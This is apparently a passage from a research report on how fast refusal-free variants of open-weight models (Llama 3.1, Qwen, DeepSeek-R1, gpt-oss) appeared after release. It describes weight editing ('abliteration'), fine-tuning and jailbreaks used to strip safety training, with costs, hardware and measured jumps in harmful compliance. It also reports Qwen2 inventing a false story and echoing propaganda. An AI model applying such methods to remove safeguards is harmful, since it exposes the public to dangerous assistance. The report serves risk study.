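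*Badllama 3* also cites failspy's 70B model as a high-quality public variant and puts its lag at 20 days, one more than the catalogue date implies. A training run took 45 minutes, so computing time was a small part of the wait by either count. Volkov expected the cost to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025. That would save an individual a dollar or two and could shorten a lag of nearly three weeks by at most 45 minutes.

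## Llama 3.1 405B and the effect of model size

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, each with a base model and an instruct model. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes the 405B model as the first openly available model to rival the best closed ones. An uncensored 8B version appeared within three days of the release. The first uncensored 405B version appeared about three weeks after the release, a short delay for a model 50 times the size, although very few people could run it at home.

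### Meta's safety training

Meta again did most of its safety work in post-training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it trained the models to refuse adversarial prompts and to answer similar-looking "borderline" prompts helpfully. It used both kinds first as supervised examples and then in preference optimization. Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals, possibly in response to complaints about Llama 2-Chat's lecturing.

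Larger models learned safety behavior more easily. The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe, and larger models were better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. But the experiments on Llama 2-Chat had shown that better refusals aren't necessarily harder to remove.

Meta also published Llama Guard, an optional separate model that filters requests and answers.

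### The first variants at each size

| Size | Variant | Starting weights | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Lexi | Instruct | 26 July 2024 | 3 |
| Probably 70B | Chat-Uncensored | Not stated | By 28 July 2024 | 5 at most |
| 70B | Hermes 3 | Base | By 15 August 2024 | 23 at most |
| 405B | Hermes 3 | Base | 13–16 August 2024 | 21–24 |
| 405B | Instruct-Uncensored | Instruct | By March 2025 | Unknown |

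The 8B date comes from Featherless' *Orenguteng/Llama-3.1-8B-Lexi-Uncensored* (2024). Orenguteng had retrained Llama 3 8B in April and did the same with Llama 3.1 8B. mlabonne's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, an edited version of the 8B instruct model, followed in late July or August.

The date of the first 70B variant is less certain. The upload history of *Meta-Llama-3.1-Chat-Uncensored-i1-GGUF* (mradermacher, 2024) shows compressed copies of an uncensored Llama 3.1 on 28 July, so the original existed by then. Its name doesn't give a size, but its maker told tachyphylaxis, in *merged*, that training had cost $40 through a commercial service. That would be a lot for an 8B model, which suggests it was the 70B. If it wasn't, the earliest 70B variant on record is Hermes 3, from mid-August.

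Nous Research, the company behind one of the early uncensored Llama 2 models, made Hermes 3 in all three Llama 3.1 sizes. It created the page for *Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-405B* on 13 August, but the first commit contained no weights. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024), dated 15 August, states that the weights are available. The *Hermes 3 405B Instruct* page on OpenRouter, a hosting service, gives the release date as 16 August.

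Nous Research built Hermes 3 from the base models and removed refusals from its training data, much as Hartford had done. Teknium and colleagues also share his view that guardrails belong in the systems people build around a model. The company's announcement, *Freedom at the Frontier*, calls Hermes 3 "unlocked, uncensored and highly steerable". Nous Research therefore intended the model to be free of refusals, but the technical report gives no refusal rate. Another volunteer later retrained the 405B version to make it uncensored, presumably because it still refused some requests.

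Hermes 3 405B nearly matched Meta's instruct model on some tests and was clearly weaker on others. It scored 85.0 on MMLU, against 86.1 for Meta's model, but 54.1 against 63.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test.

That volunteer, nicoboss, had already made an uncensored version of Meta's 405B instruct model, according to a Hugging Face post online by March 2025. It is the earliest 405B variant on record that removed Meta's safety training. The variant could be months older than the post, so the lag between the instruct model's release and the removal of its safety training might be anything up to about eight months.

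### Memory and hardware

A parameter stored at 16 bits takes up two bytes, so 405 billion parameters need 405 × 2 = 810 GB. At 4 bits, each takes half a byte, and the total falls to about 203 GB. The same calculation for the other sizes gives:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| 405B | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |

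Actual memory requirements are somewhat higher, because a running model also has to store the conversation and because compressed files usually keep some parameters at higher precision.

A standard AI server has eight GPUs. The common A100 and H100 models have 80 GB of memory each, which gives a server 640 GB in total, too little for the 405B model at 16 bits. The vLLM project (2024), which develops software for running language models, recommended 16 GPUs across two servers for the 16-bit version and one server for the 8-bit version. NVIDIA fitted a 4-bit version on two H200s, which have 141 GB each.

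None of this is home equipment. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, expected the 8B to run comfortably on a range of consumer hardware and had previously run a 70B model on a Mac with 64 GB of memory (Willison, in *Introducing Llama 3.1*). Volunteers compressed the 405B further. The smallest file in *Meta Llama 3.1 405B i1 GGUF*, which its maker labels "for the desperate", is 87 GB, or about 1.7 bits per parameter.

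Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than running a model, because training also stores a gradient for every parameter and a record of earlier gradients. Hugging Face's release notes, as copied on Collabnix, put the requirement for the 405B model at 3.25 TB. Teknium and colleagues needed at least seven servers (56 GPUs), even after moving some of the data to CPU memory, which slowed training considerably. They eventually used 16 servers.

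Training the 405B model took 2,086 GPU-hours, or about 16 hours on 128 GPUs, so it accounts for less than a day of the three-week lag. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost roughly $6,300. The 70B model took 13.5 hours on 48 GPUs. Nous Research also spent time on trial runs and on its training data, which it began collecting in March and finished in August.

Methods that needed less compute were available almost as early. By 7 August, someone had published a QLoRA fine-tune of the 405B base model, *outputs/out/qlora-llama3_1-405b*, though apparently not to remove refusals. When nicoboss later retrained Hermes 3 405B, the run took 7.3 hours on four rented A100s, according to *Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 405B Uncensored*. The training log lists five GPUs, but even with five, the total is 37 GPU-hours, less than a fiftieth of what Nous Research used.

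The Dolphin team, whose model series Hartford started, was therefore wrong to write that nobody had trained the 405B outside large computing clusters. The team made its own uncensored 405B on a single server, starting from another organization's chat version, and the model complied with every request in a refusal test by Nous Research.

### Why editing was harder than retraining

Editing the weights had been the easier method for Llama 3, but it lost much of its advantage at 405B because the usual editing tools require 16-bit weights, which don't fit on one server. Fine-tuning with QLoRA needs only 4-bit weights.

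As a shortcut for the smaller sizes, volunteers could take the difference between Llama 3 and an edited Llama 3 and apply it to Llama 3.1. When User8213 asked for a 405B version in *Are you working on uncensoring 405B and lorablating it?*, the reply was that this couldn't work because there was no 405B Llama 3 to edit.

The reply also suggested that Llama 3.1 was harder to edit because its safety training seemed to involve more layers. Later tests make that unlikely. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) edited the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models, which then complied with at least 98% of harmful requests. They could not make a good edited version of the 405B, which they could handle only in 8-bit form, probably because of hardware and software limits rather than any protection by Meta.

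Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI retrained the 405B instruct model on a single eight-GPU server, using 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Its compliance with requests about biological weapons rose from 3% to 80%, and with requests about cyberattacks from 5% to 87%.

### What removing safeguards exposes at each size

The same researchers wanted to know whether removing safeguards matters more for larger models. They separately measured how often a model complied with harmful requests and how accurately it answered multiple-choice questions testing knowledge related to dangerous subjects. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them.

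Multiplying the two gives a rough score for what a malicious user could get out of the model. A model that knows 80% of the answers and complies half the time scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The "safety gap" is the difference between the scores before and after the safeguards are gone. These are the results for biology, with the scores worked out from the published rates:

| Model | Accuracy after retraining | Compliance before and after | Score before | Score after | Gap |
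|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap between the scores before and after retraining roughly doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but it dips at 70B because that model already complied with 18% of the requests as released. The score after retraining rises with each increase in model size. Testing only the original models would not reveal this, because the 405B scored almost as low as the 1B before retraining.

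The score is flawed because a model's willingness to answer can make up for its lack of knowledge. The edited 8B model complied with 98% of the biology requests and so scored 0.73, higher than the retrained 405B, but this is not good evidence that the 8B is more dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the score as a proxy and note that it may overestimate danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. The accuracy column, which rises from 57% to 85%, is better evidence on the effect of model size.

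Retraining also degraded larger models less. On harmless trivia questions, answer quality fell from 93% to 70% for the 8B model, but only from 97% to 92% for the 405B model.

### Whether size protects a model

Llama 3.1 supports only a limited version of Tse and colleagues' argument that model size confines the risk mostly to well-resourced actors. Size could delay the first variant stripped of safety behavior and reduce the number of people able to use one, but the evidence for these two effects differs.

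The delay was modest. Hermes 3 405B came out about three weeks after Llama 3.1, and Nous Research spent much of that time on work it was doing for all three sizes anyway. Removing safety behavior from the 405B instruct model may have taken much longer, but cost does not explain this well. The user who asked about the $40 model had found eight H100s to rent for about $5 an hour and was considering a 405B version.

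Lack of interest probably explains more, since a hobbyist with a gaming PC has little use for a 405B variant. At one point, the page for nicoboss's retrained Hermes showed no downloads in the previous month, although the model may have been new. A long lag caused by lack of interest is weak evidence of how hard the job is, and the lag could shrink quickly if somebody had a strong reason to do the work.

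Fewer people can run a model this large, which is a more substantial protection, but only against people who must run the model themselves. Nous Research let anyone talk to Hermes 3 405B on Discord, and OpenRouter offered it as a paid service, so users didn't need their own hardware to run it. A host can choose to restore some of the safeguards of a closed model. The same reasoning applies to the full-size DeepSeek-R1 and the very large models of 2026.

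Any protection from size also fades as smaller models improve. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B on 6 December 2024, less than five months after the 405B. huihui_ai's *llama3.3-abliterated* describes its performance as similar to the 405B's. In FAR.AI's tests it scored slightly lower, with 82% against 85% on the biology questions and 65% against 73% on chemistry. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) dates an edited version to 11 December, five days after the release. The compressed file is 43 GB, small enough for the kind of Mac Willison used, and the Ollama page eventually showed about 37,500 downloads.

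## Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, 2024 to mid-2025

By mid-2025, people were publishing uncensored versions of Chinese open-weight models about as often as of Western ones. Most of the Chinese models came from Alibaba's Qwen family. Versions edited to answer harmful requests appeared four days after Qwen2 came out in June 2024, and within about a day of Qwen2.5's release that September. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, and the first edited copies of its small "distilled" versions appeared two days later. The first dated change to the full 671B model came 29 days after release and concerned Chinese political subjects, not harmful requests.

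### The first Qwen variants

| Model | Released | Variant published | Starting weights | Method | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | 7 June 2024 | 7 June | Base | Training | 0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7 June 2024 | 8 June | Instruct | Editing, for political refusals | 1 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 7 June 2024 | 11 June | Instruct | Editing | 4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 7 June 2024 | 14 June | Instruct | Editing | 7 |
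| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 September 2024 | 19 September | Instruct | Editing | 0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 28 November | Reasoning model | Editing | 27 at most |
| QwQ-32B | 5 March 2025 | 7 March | Reasoning model | Editing | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29 April 2025 | 29 or 30 April | Instruct | Editing | 0 or 1 |

The release date for Qwen2 comes from *Qwen2-72B*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's model catalogue. Alibaba published base and instruct models in five sizes, from 0.5B to 72B. Unlike Mistral's early models, the largest instruct model had plenty of safety behavior to remove. Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the models, tested it with jailbreak prompts in nine languages. On average, it gave harmful answers to 0% of requests about illegal activity, 2% of those about fraud and 2% of those about violating privacy, but 31% of those about pornography. GPT-4's results were similar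 in all four categories. Qwen published no such figures for the small models that volunteers edited first.

The 72B Dolphin model from Hartford's team has a lag of zero, almost certainly because the team had the base weights before the public did. Fireworks AI's hosting page, *Dolphin 2.9.2 Qwen2 72B* (2024), gives a creation date of 7 June, the day Qwen2 came out. Featherless' *dphn/dolphin-2.9.2-qwen2-72b* (2024) gives 27 May, eleven days before the release, which is probably when the team created its repository. The team had needed two and a half days to train a model a ninth of the size, so it could hardly have trained the 72B model on release day. Qwen also thanked Dolphin in its announcement as one of the projects that had supported it. In any case, the team started from the base model.

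The first edited version came a day later, on 8 June, according to Featherless' *augmxnt/Qwen2-7B-Instruct-deccp* (2024), but its maker was targeting refusals about Chinese politics. Featherless' *trollek/Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct-Abliterated* (2024), dated 11 June, describes a similar edit that also used data about harmful behavior. The best-documented date is 14 June, when the repository history of natong19's *Qwen2-7B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) shows the files being added.

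Alibaba (2024) announced Qwen2.5 at a conference in Hangzhou on 19 September, and Featherless' *huihui-ai/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) gives the same date for an edited 7B model. If Alibaba's date is local and Featherless' date is in UTC, the gap could be as long as 32 hours, which is still much shorter than the 19 days between Llama 3's release and failspy's edited versions of it a few months earlier.

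The same-day date for the first edited version of Qwen3 is uncertain. Willison wrote in *Qwen 3 offers a case study* on 29 April 2025 that the models had been out for only a few hours. Featherless' *mlabonne/Qwen3-8B-abliterated* (2025) dates an edited 8B version to that day, but its maker describes trying different recipes on several sizes of Qwen3, which is hard to do in an afternoon. The page may have been created before the weights were finished. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Qwen3-8B-abliterated* (2025) is dated 30 April, which doesn't raise this doubt, so a lag of about one day is the safer estimate.

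### How huihui-ai made editing routine

The account huihui-ai made the Qwen2.5 model, both QwQ models and the second Qwen3 model listed here. It also made the first edited versions of R1's distilled models. According to 10a Labs, it had published 192 original uncensored models by early March 2026.

Volunteers could edit models this quickly partly because the software had changed. The original editing code relied on a research library for inspecting models, which couldn't open a new design until somebody added support for it, and Qwen2 wasn't supported when it came out. Another volunteer had written a version that needed only the standard software for running models. Developers want that software to work on release day, and Qwen worked with the maintainers of such tools before its launches. As a result, volunteers can also edit a model on the first day.

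The huihui-ai account changed its descriptions little from one model to the next. It calls the edit a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation" on its pages for QwQ-32B, R1's distilled models and Qwen3. On the QwQ-32B page, it also asks for donations, suggesting the price of a cup of coffee.

Huihui-ai kept the lags short by publishing crude versions and fixing them later. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* (2024) dates the second version to 22 September, three days after the first. The second version scored 77.82 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, which was higher than both the first version and Alibaba's original. For Qwen3, huihui-ai switched to what it called a "new and faster method", then replaced the 14B version made with it. Counting only variants that work well would perhaps add a few days to the lags.

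Some models still went unedited for weeks. Featherless' *huihui-ai/Qwen3-32B-abliterated* (2025) is dated 6 June 2025, 38 days after Qwen3's release, although huihui-ai had edited another 32B reasoning model within two days of its release that March. Because the two models are the same size, hardware can't explain the difference. By this point, the lag for a given model depended a good deal on what a few volunteers chose to work on first.

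### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the full model

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working before it answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, it attracted attention by coming close to the best closed reasoning models at a much lower cost. DeepSeek released it with several far smaller models it had made by distillation.

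Distillation uses a large model's output to train a smaller one. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions to many problems, then fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models to produce similar ones. The smaller model receives none of R1's parameters, and it keeps its own design and most of its existing knowledge, but it learns to work through problems the way R1 does. This can be very effective. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B* reports a score of 87% for the 14B model on hard competition math problems, against 65% for the model DeepSeek released in December 2024. The 14B model ranked fifth of the 105 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time.

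| R1 model (released 20 January 2025) | Variant published | Purpose | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 14B | 22 January | Removing refusals | 2 |
| Distilled 32B | 22 January | Removing refusals | 2 |
| Distilled 7B | 29 January | Removing refusals | 9 |
| Full 671B | 18 February | Answering on Chinese political subjects | 29 |
| Full 671B | Unknown | Removing refusals of harmful requests | Unknown |

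The two earliest dates come from Featherless' *huihui-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B-abliterated* (2025) and *huihui-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-abliterated* (2025). A revised 14B version followed on 23 January, according to Featherless' *huihui-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B-abliterated-v2* (2025).

The small models came first because they used the Qwen and Llama designs, which huihui-ai's code already handled, and because hobbyists could run them. The full model had a different design and needed 671 GB of memory even at 8 bits per parameter, slightly too much for a standard eight-GPU server.

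The January models are uncensored versions of R1's distilled models, not of R1 itself. Any refusals in a distilled model could have come from R1's answers or from the Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek started with, so removing them doesn't show how firmly R1 had learned to refuse. The names make these models easy to mistake for R1. For example, huihui-ai distributed its edited 8B model, which is a Llama, through Ollama under a name that leaves out the word "distill".

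The full R1's size also gave less protection than a long lag would suggest. When Qwen released QwQ-32B on 5 March, it said the model performed comparably to the full R1. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes that statement and notes that compressed copies were already available, the smallest 17.2 GB. Featherless' *huihui-ai/QwQ-32B-abliterated* (2025) dates a version with the refusals edited out to 7 March. If Qwen's comparison was fair, people could get a model roughly as capable as R1, without the refusals, that ran on a good home computer 46 days after R1's release.

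### Whether reasoning made refusals harder to remove

A reasoning model can start to refuse at more points in its output. Llama 2-Chat's safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of its replies, which were usually an apology. A reasoning model starts by reasoning instead, and may write several paragraphs about a request before it settles on an answer. An edit that stops it from opening with "I cannot" might therefore leave it able to reason its way to a refusal. The edit can also cause a new problem by damaging the model's habit of reasoning before it answers.

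The people who made the edits reported problems. Qwen3 can answer with or without written reasoning, and mlabonne, in *Qwen3-8B-abliterated*, found that the reasoning mode interfered with the model's non-reasoning refusals, which made the work "more challenging". No single procedure suited every size of Qwen3, which qualifies the earlier finding that one procedure worked on 13 chat models. On its page for the distilled Llama 8B, huihui-ai offered a workaround for when the edited model still refused or skipped its reasoning. Featherless' *huihui-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-abliterated* (2025) mentions minor encoding problems and slightly worse performance.

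None of this caused much delay. Edited versions of the 14B and 32B distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B each appeared two days after release, and Qwen3 took about one day, compared with a day or so for Qwen2.5, which didn't reason. The distilled 7B model took nine days, but huihui-ai had already edited the two larger ones by then, so reasoning is unlikely to explain the wait. Reasoning seems to have made a clean result harder to get without preventing quick, rough releases. Featherless repeats a 100% pass rate on harmful instructions for huihui-ai's Qwen3 8B, but a test for refusals doesn't measure whether the reasoning behind the answers is still sound.

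A two-day lag would also mean little if the unedited models seldom refused, as was true of Mistral 7B Instruct. The best-known tests of an altered R1 don't show how often the original refused plainly harmful requests, because they measured the altered model's behavior on Chinese politics.

### Two meanings of "censorship"

People who call a Chinese model censored may mean that it refuses harmful requests, as Llama does, or that it avoids subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The Decoder's *Qwen2 sets new standards for open source language models* reported that Qwen2 was about as safe as GPT-4 on harmful requests and would not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

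Leonard Lin, a developer considering Qwen2 as a starting point for fine-tuning, spent the weekend after its release studying its political censorship. Lin published the results on Hugging Face as *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*. Lin had two chatbots suggest sensitive topics, then put questions about them to the 7B instruct model and kept about 95 that it reliably refused to answer. The questions covered Tiananmen and other protests, the Uyghurs, civil rights and ways around China's internet controls.

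Refusal was only part of the behavior. When Lin asked the same questions in Chinese, the model refused over 80% less often, but it tended to lecture the user or repeat the government's position. It also made things up. Asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found in a hut in 2022, it declined to answer in English but in Chinese told a story about a woman who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s. A reader who didn't know the case could easily have believed this story, which arguably makes it worse than a refusal.

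Lin then edited the model, producing the version dated 8 June. The refusal rate on these questions fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. General ability hardly changed, with the overall score on a mixed benchmark falling from 0.4345 to 0.4285. But the answers that replaced the refusals were no more accurate. In English, the edited model now called the Uyghur internment camps "a complete lie", much as the original had in Chinese.

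Editing removes the model's tendency to refuse but leaves the answer it learned in training. For a harmful request, that answer is mostly knowledge from pretraining, so the edited model gives the user what they asked for. For a question about Xinjiang, Alibaba's post-training appears to have shaped the answer as well.

Lin found little or no such slant in the Dolphin models, which started from Qwen2's base weights. That fits with post-training being responsible, but a base model isn't necessarily neutral. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) point out that text that has survived state censorship is a skewed sample, and that a model trained on it may be less likely to express prohibited views, even if it was never taught to refuse.

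Chinese developers' models also differ from one another in political bias. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a later test posted on LessWrong, found far less of it in Qwen3-32B than in a model from MiniMax, another Chinese company. The test used a language model as the judge, and the model it rated least biased was a close relative of that judge, so the exact ranking may be unreliable.

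### Perplexity's R1 1776

The best-known altered version of R1 targeted political censorship. Perplexity, an American AI search company, wanted to use R1 in its products but considered it unusable as released. In an example reproduced on Ollama's *r1-1776* page, someone asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1's answer didn't address the share price and instead repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan.

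Perplexity released the weights of its version of R1 on 18 February 2025, according to There's AI For That's *R1 1776*. eWeek says the name refers to freedom of information. The company identified about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors and gathered about 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. It then retrained R1 on answers to these prompts, including the reasoning that led to each answer. Including the reasoning mattered because a reasoning model trained only on answers could stop working through problems before answering.

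Retraining suited this job better than editing would have. Lin's edit had removed refusals, but the model then gave the official line. Perplexity trained on different answers, which can change what a model says as well as whether it answers.

To test the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 questions in several languages, and human annotators and language models judged how likely each model was to evade them or give overly sanitized answers. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the new model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that it kept R1's math and reasoning ability. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the new model with R1 on four benchmarks of knowledge, reading and math and also reports that the retraining left overall performance intact.

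The evidence that R1 1776 became more forthcoming is reasonably good, given the size of the test. Calling the model "unbiased" requires more evidence. Perplexity picked the subjects, produced the training answers and designed the evaluation, which tested for evasiveness on subjects censored by Beijing and so couldn't detect a slant in some other direction. One of Hartford's readers had raised the same objection to his filtering in 2023.

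Perplexity made R1 1776 to change R1's answers about China, and its tests didn't cover requests for help with crimes or weapons, so the model shouldn't count as the first refusal-free version of the full R1. Retraining can weaken safety refusals by accident, so R1 1776 may also have become more compliant with those requests, but confirming this would need a separate test. The release does show that a company with enough hardware could change the behavior of a 671B reasoning model within a month. Someone with the same resources and different training examples could presumably have removed its other refusals just as quickly.

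### The rise of Chinese-origin models

Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored repositories in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, according to 10a Labs. The share then ranged between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese-origin repositories over the whole period.

These percentages include compressed copies, merges and datasets as well as original models, so a popular original is counted many times. They leave out repositories whose origin 10a Labs couldn't determine. Models like DeepSeek's distilled Llamas are hard to classify because a Chinese company made them from an American model.

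The increase could mean that people came to prefer Chinese models for this purpose, or simply that there were more good ones to modify. 10a Labs favors the second explanation, mainly because the most productive accounts didn't all move in the same direction. huihui-ai used Chinese models for 61% of its originals, but two other leading accounts, MuXodious and DavidAU, used Western models 83% and 69% of the time.

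The preferences of one account, huihui-ai, can't explain the overall figure either. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of its models. If they copied its Chinese and Western models at the same rate, removing the account and those copies from the data would lower the Chinese share for the whole period from 38% to about 34%.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a different set of repositories and found a similar shift. Qwen's share of uncensored repositories was 16.6% before March 2025 and 32.1% afterwards. The share of Google's Gemma grew proportionally faster, from 4.2% to 11.9%, which is hard to explain by a preference for Chinese models in particular. Sokhansanj attributes Qwen's growth to rising worldwide adoption, multilingual ability and good documentation for fine-tuning, and Gemma's to its range of model sizes.

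Licensing and timing probably also helped Qwen. With Qwen2, Alibaba moved every size except the 72B to a standard permissive license. Qwen3 came out early in the quarter when the Chinese share peaked, and several of its models were small enough to run on home computers. Meta had released Llama 4 a few weeks before, and Willison thought the response was muted partly because so few people had the hardware to run it. Hobbyists who would once have modified the latest small Llama could modify a small Qwen3 model instead.

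Availability is only part of the explanation, because people also choose among the available models. Phi's share of uncensored repositories fell from 3.5% to 1.4% even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but a lack of interest in Phi would also explain the decline.

Neither study compares these shares with the Chinese share of all new models and derivatives on Hugging Face, which would be the proper test. If that share also rose to around half, the rise among uncensored models only reflected the wider market. Availability is still the better explanation on the present evidence, since Gemma rose alongside Qwen and leading accounts kept using mostly Western models.

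## gpt-oss after its release in August 2025

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A version of the 20B model with its refusals removed appeared about a day later. OpenAI had expected this, and before the release its researchers had removed the refusals from the 120B model to find out how dangerous it could become.

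### Safety work before the release

OpenAI did not publish a base model for gpt-oss, so developers who wanted a version that didn't refuse could not start from one, as Sung, Hartford and Nous Research had done with other models. They had to start from weights that already had OpenAI's safety training.

OpenAI had also tried to keep some dangerous knowledge out of the gpt-oss weights. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it reused filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful text from the pretraining data, especially about hazardous biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also roughly halved the data from several biology datasets.

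OpenAI taught the models to refuse using "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. On the company's standard test of disallowed requests, both models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar ability. They did better than o4-mini on a harder set of longer conversations.

OpenAI warned in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. Other developers had mostly reported how often a model refused requests in its released form. Wallace and colleagues considered this a flaw, because an attacker can modify the model before using it.

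### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues published their study on the day of the release. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained a near-final copy of the 120B model as this attacker might, using OpenAI's own training software.

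Before the public could download gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI had already trained a version that refused almost no unsafe requests. It used an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with them. The model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI never released this version, so it isn't counted here among the refusal-free variants.

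The researchers then trained one copy to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They trained the biology copy to search the web and gave it training material that experts helped prepare. They trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers compared both copies with o3, a stronger closed model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", a danger level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the biology copy with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

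| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss-120b against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | About level with all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |
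| Four tests run with SecureBio, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released, so the last row doesn't include them.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the altered model's gains in biology to the loss of refusals and to its use of the web. The released model scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered one scored above the experts' mark of about 20%. The specialist training, which only a wealthy attacker could afford, apparently added less. A volunteer who only strips out the refusals may therefore get much of what the study's attacker got.

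In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered copy did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error and its score was below o3's. The researchers estimated that the altered copy would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. Every model, including o3, failed all the simulated attacks on computer networks unless it received hints.

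OpenAI concluded that even the altered 120B model did not reach High in either field and that releasing it would add little to what people could already do with open-weight models. The ICLR abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the net new harm from the release as limited.

### The sequence after release

| Date (2025) | Version | What its maker did | Days after release |
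|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | First abliterated 20B | Edited the weights | 1 |
| 7 August | Compressed copy of it | Repackaged the edited model | 2 |
| By 18 August | Morris's 20B "base" | Retrained a small part | 13 at most |
| By 31 August | Jinx 20B | Not disclosed | 26 at most |
| 27 September | Second abliterated 20B | Fine-tuned the first one | 53 |
| By 17 November | Edited 120B | Edited the weights | 104 at most |

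The table leaves out jailbreak prompts, which people were sharing within days of the release, perhaps within hours. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the newsletter writer thezvi mentions one that a user claimed worked nearly every time. He also mentions one from Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, and says it took some effort.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours attacking the 20B model and found it "exceptionally robust" to jailbreaks. They eventually got an answer to every request they tried, but only by adjusting their prompts by hand and retrying. That resistance was useful to a company running the official model as a public chatbot, but it made no difference to someone who could edit the weights.

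The first edited version came from huihui-ai, which had also quickly edited Qwen and DeepSeek models. PromptLayer's catalogue page *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated* gives the repository's creation date as 6 August, but the repository could have been empty at first. PromptLayer's *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf* dates a compressed copy by another volunteer, DavidAU, to 7 August, and making that copy required the finished weights. This is also a creation date, so neither date is conclusive, but together they make a lag of one or two days very likely.

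thezvi had mocked the idea that a developer's safety work could survive "two days of the internet working to remove it". For the 20B model, that was about right.

gpt-oss is a better test of safety training than the first variants of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. It was released without a base model, so everyone had to start from the safety-trained weights, and the 20B model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests in a test published in August 2025. Withholding the base model didn't lengthen the time people took to strip the safety behavior, because by 2025 they could edit the released model quickly.

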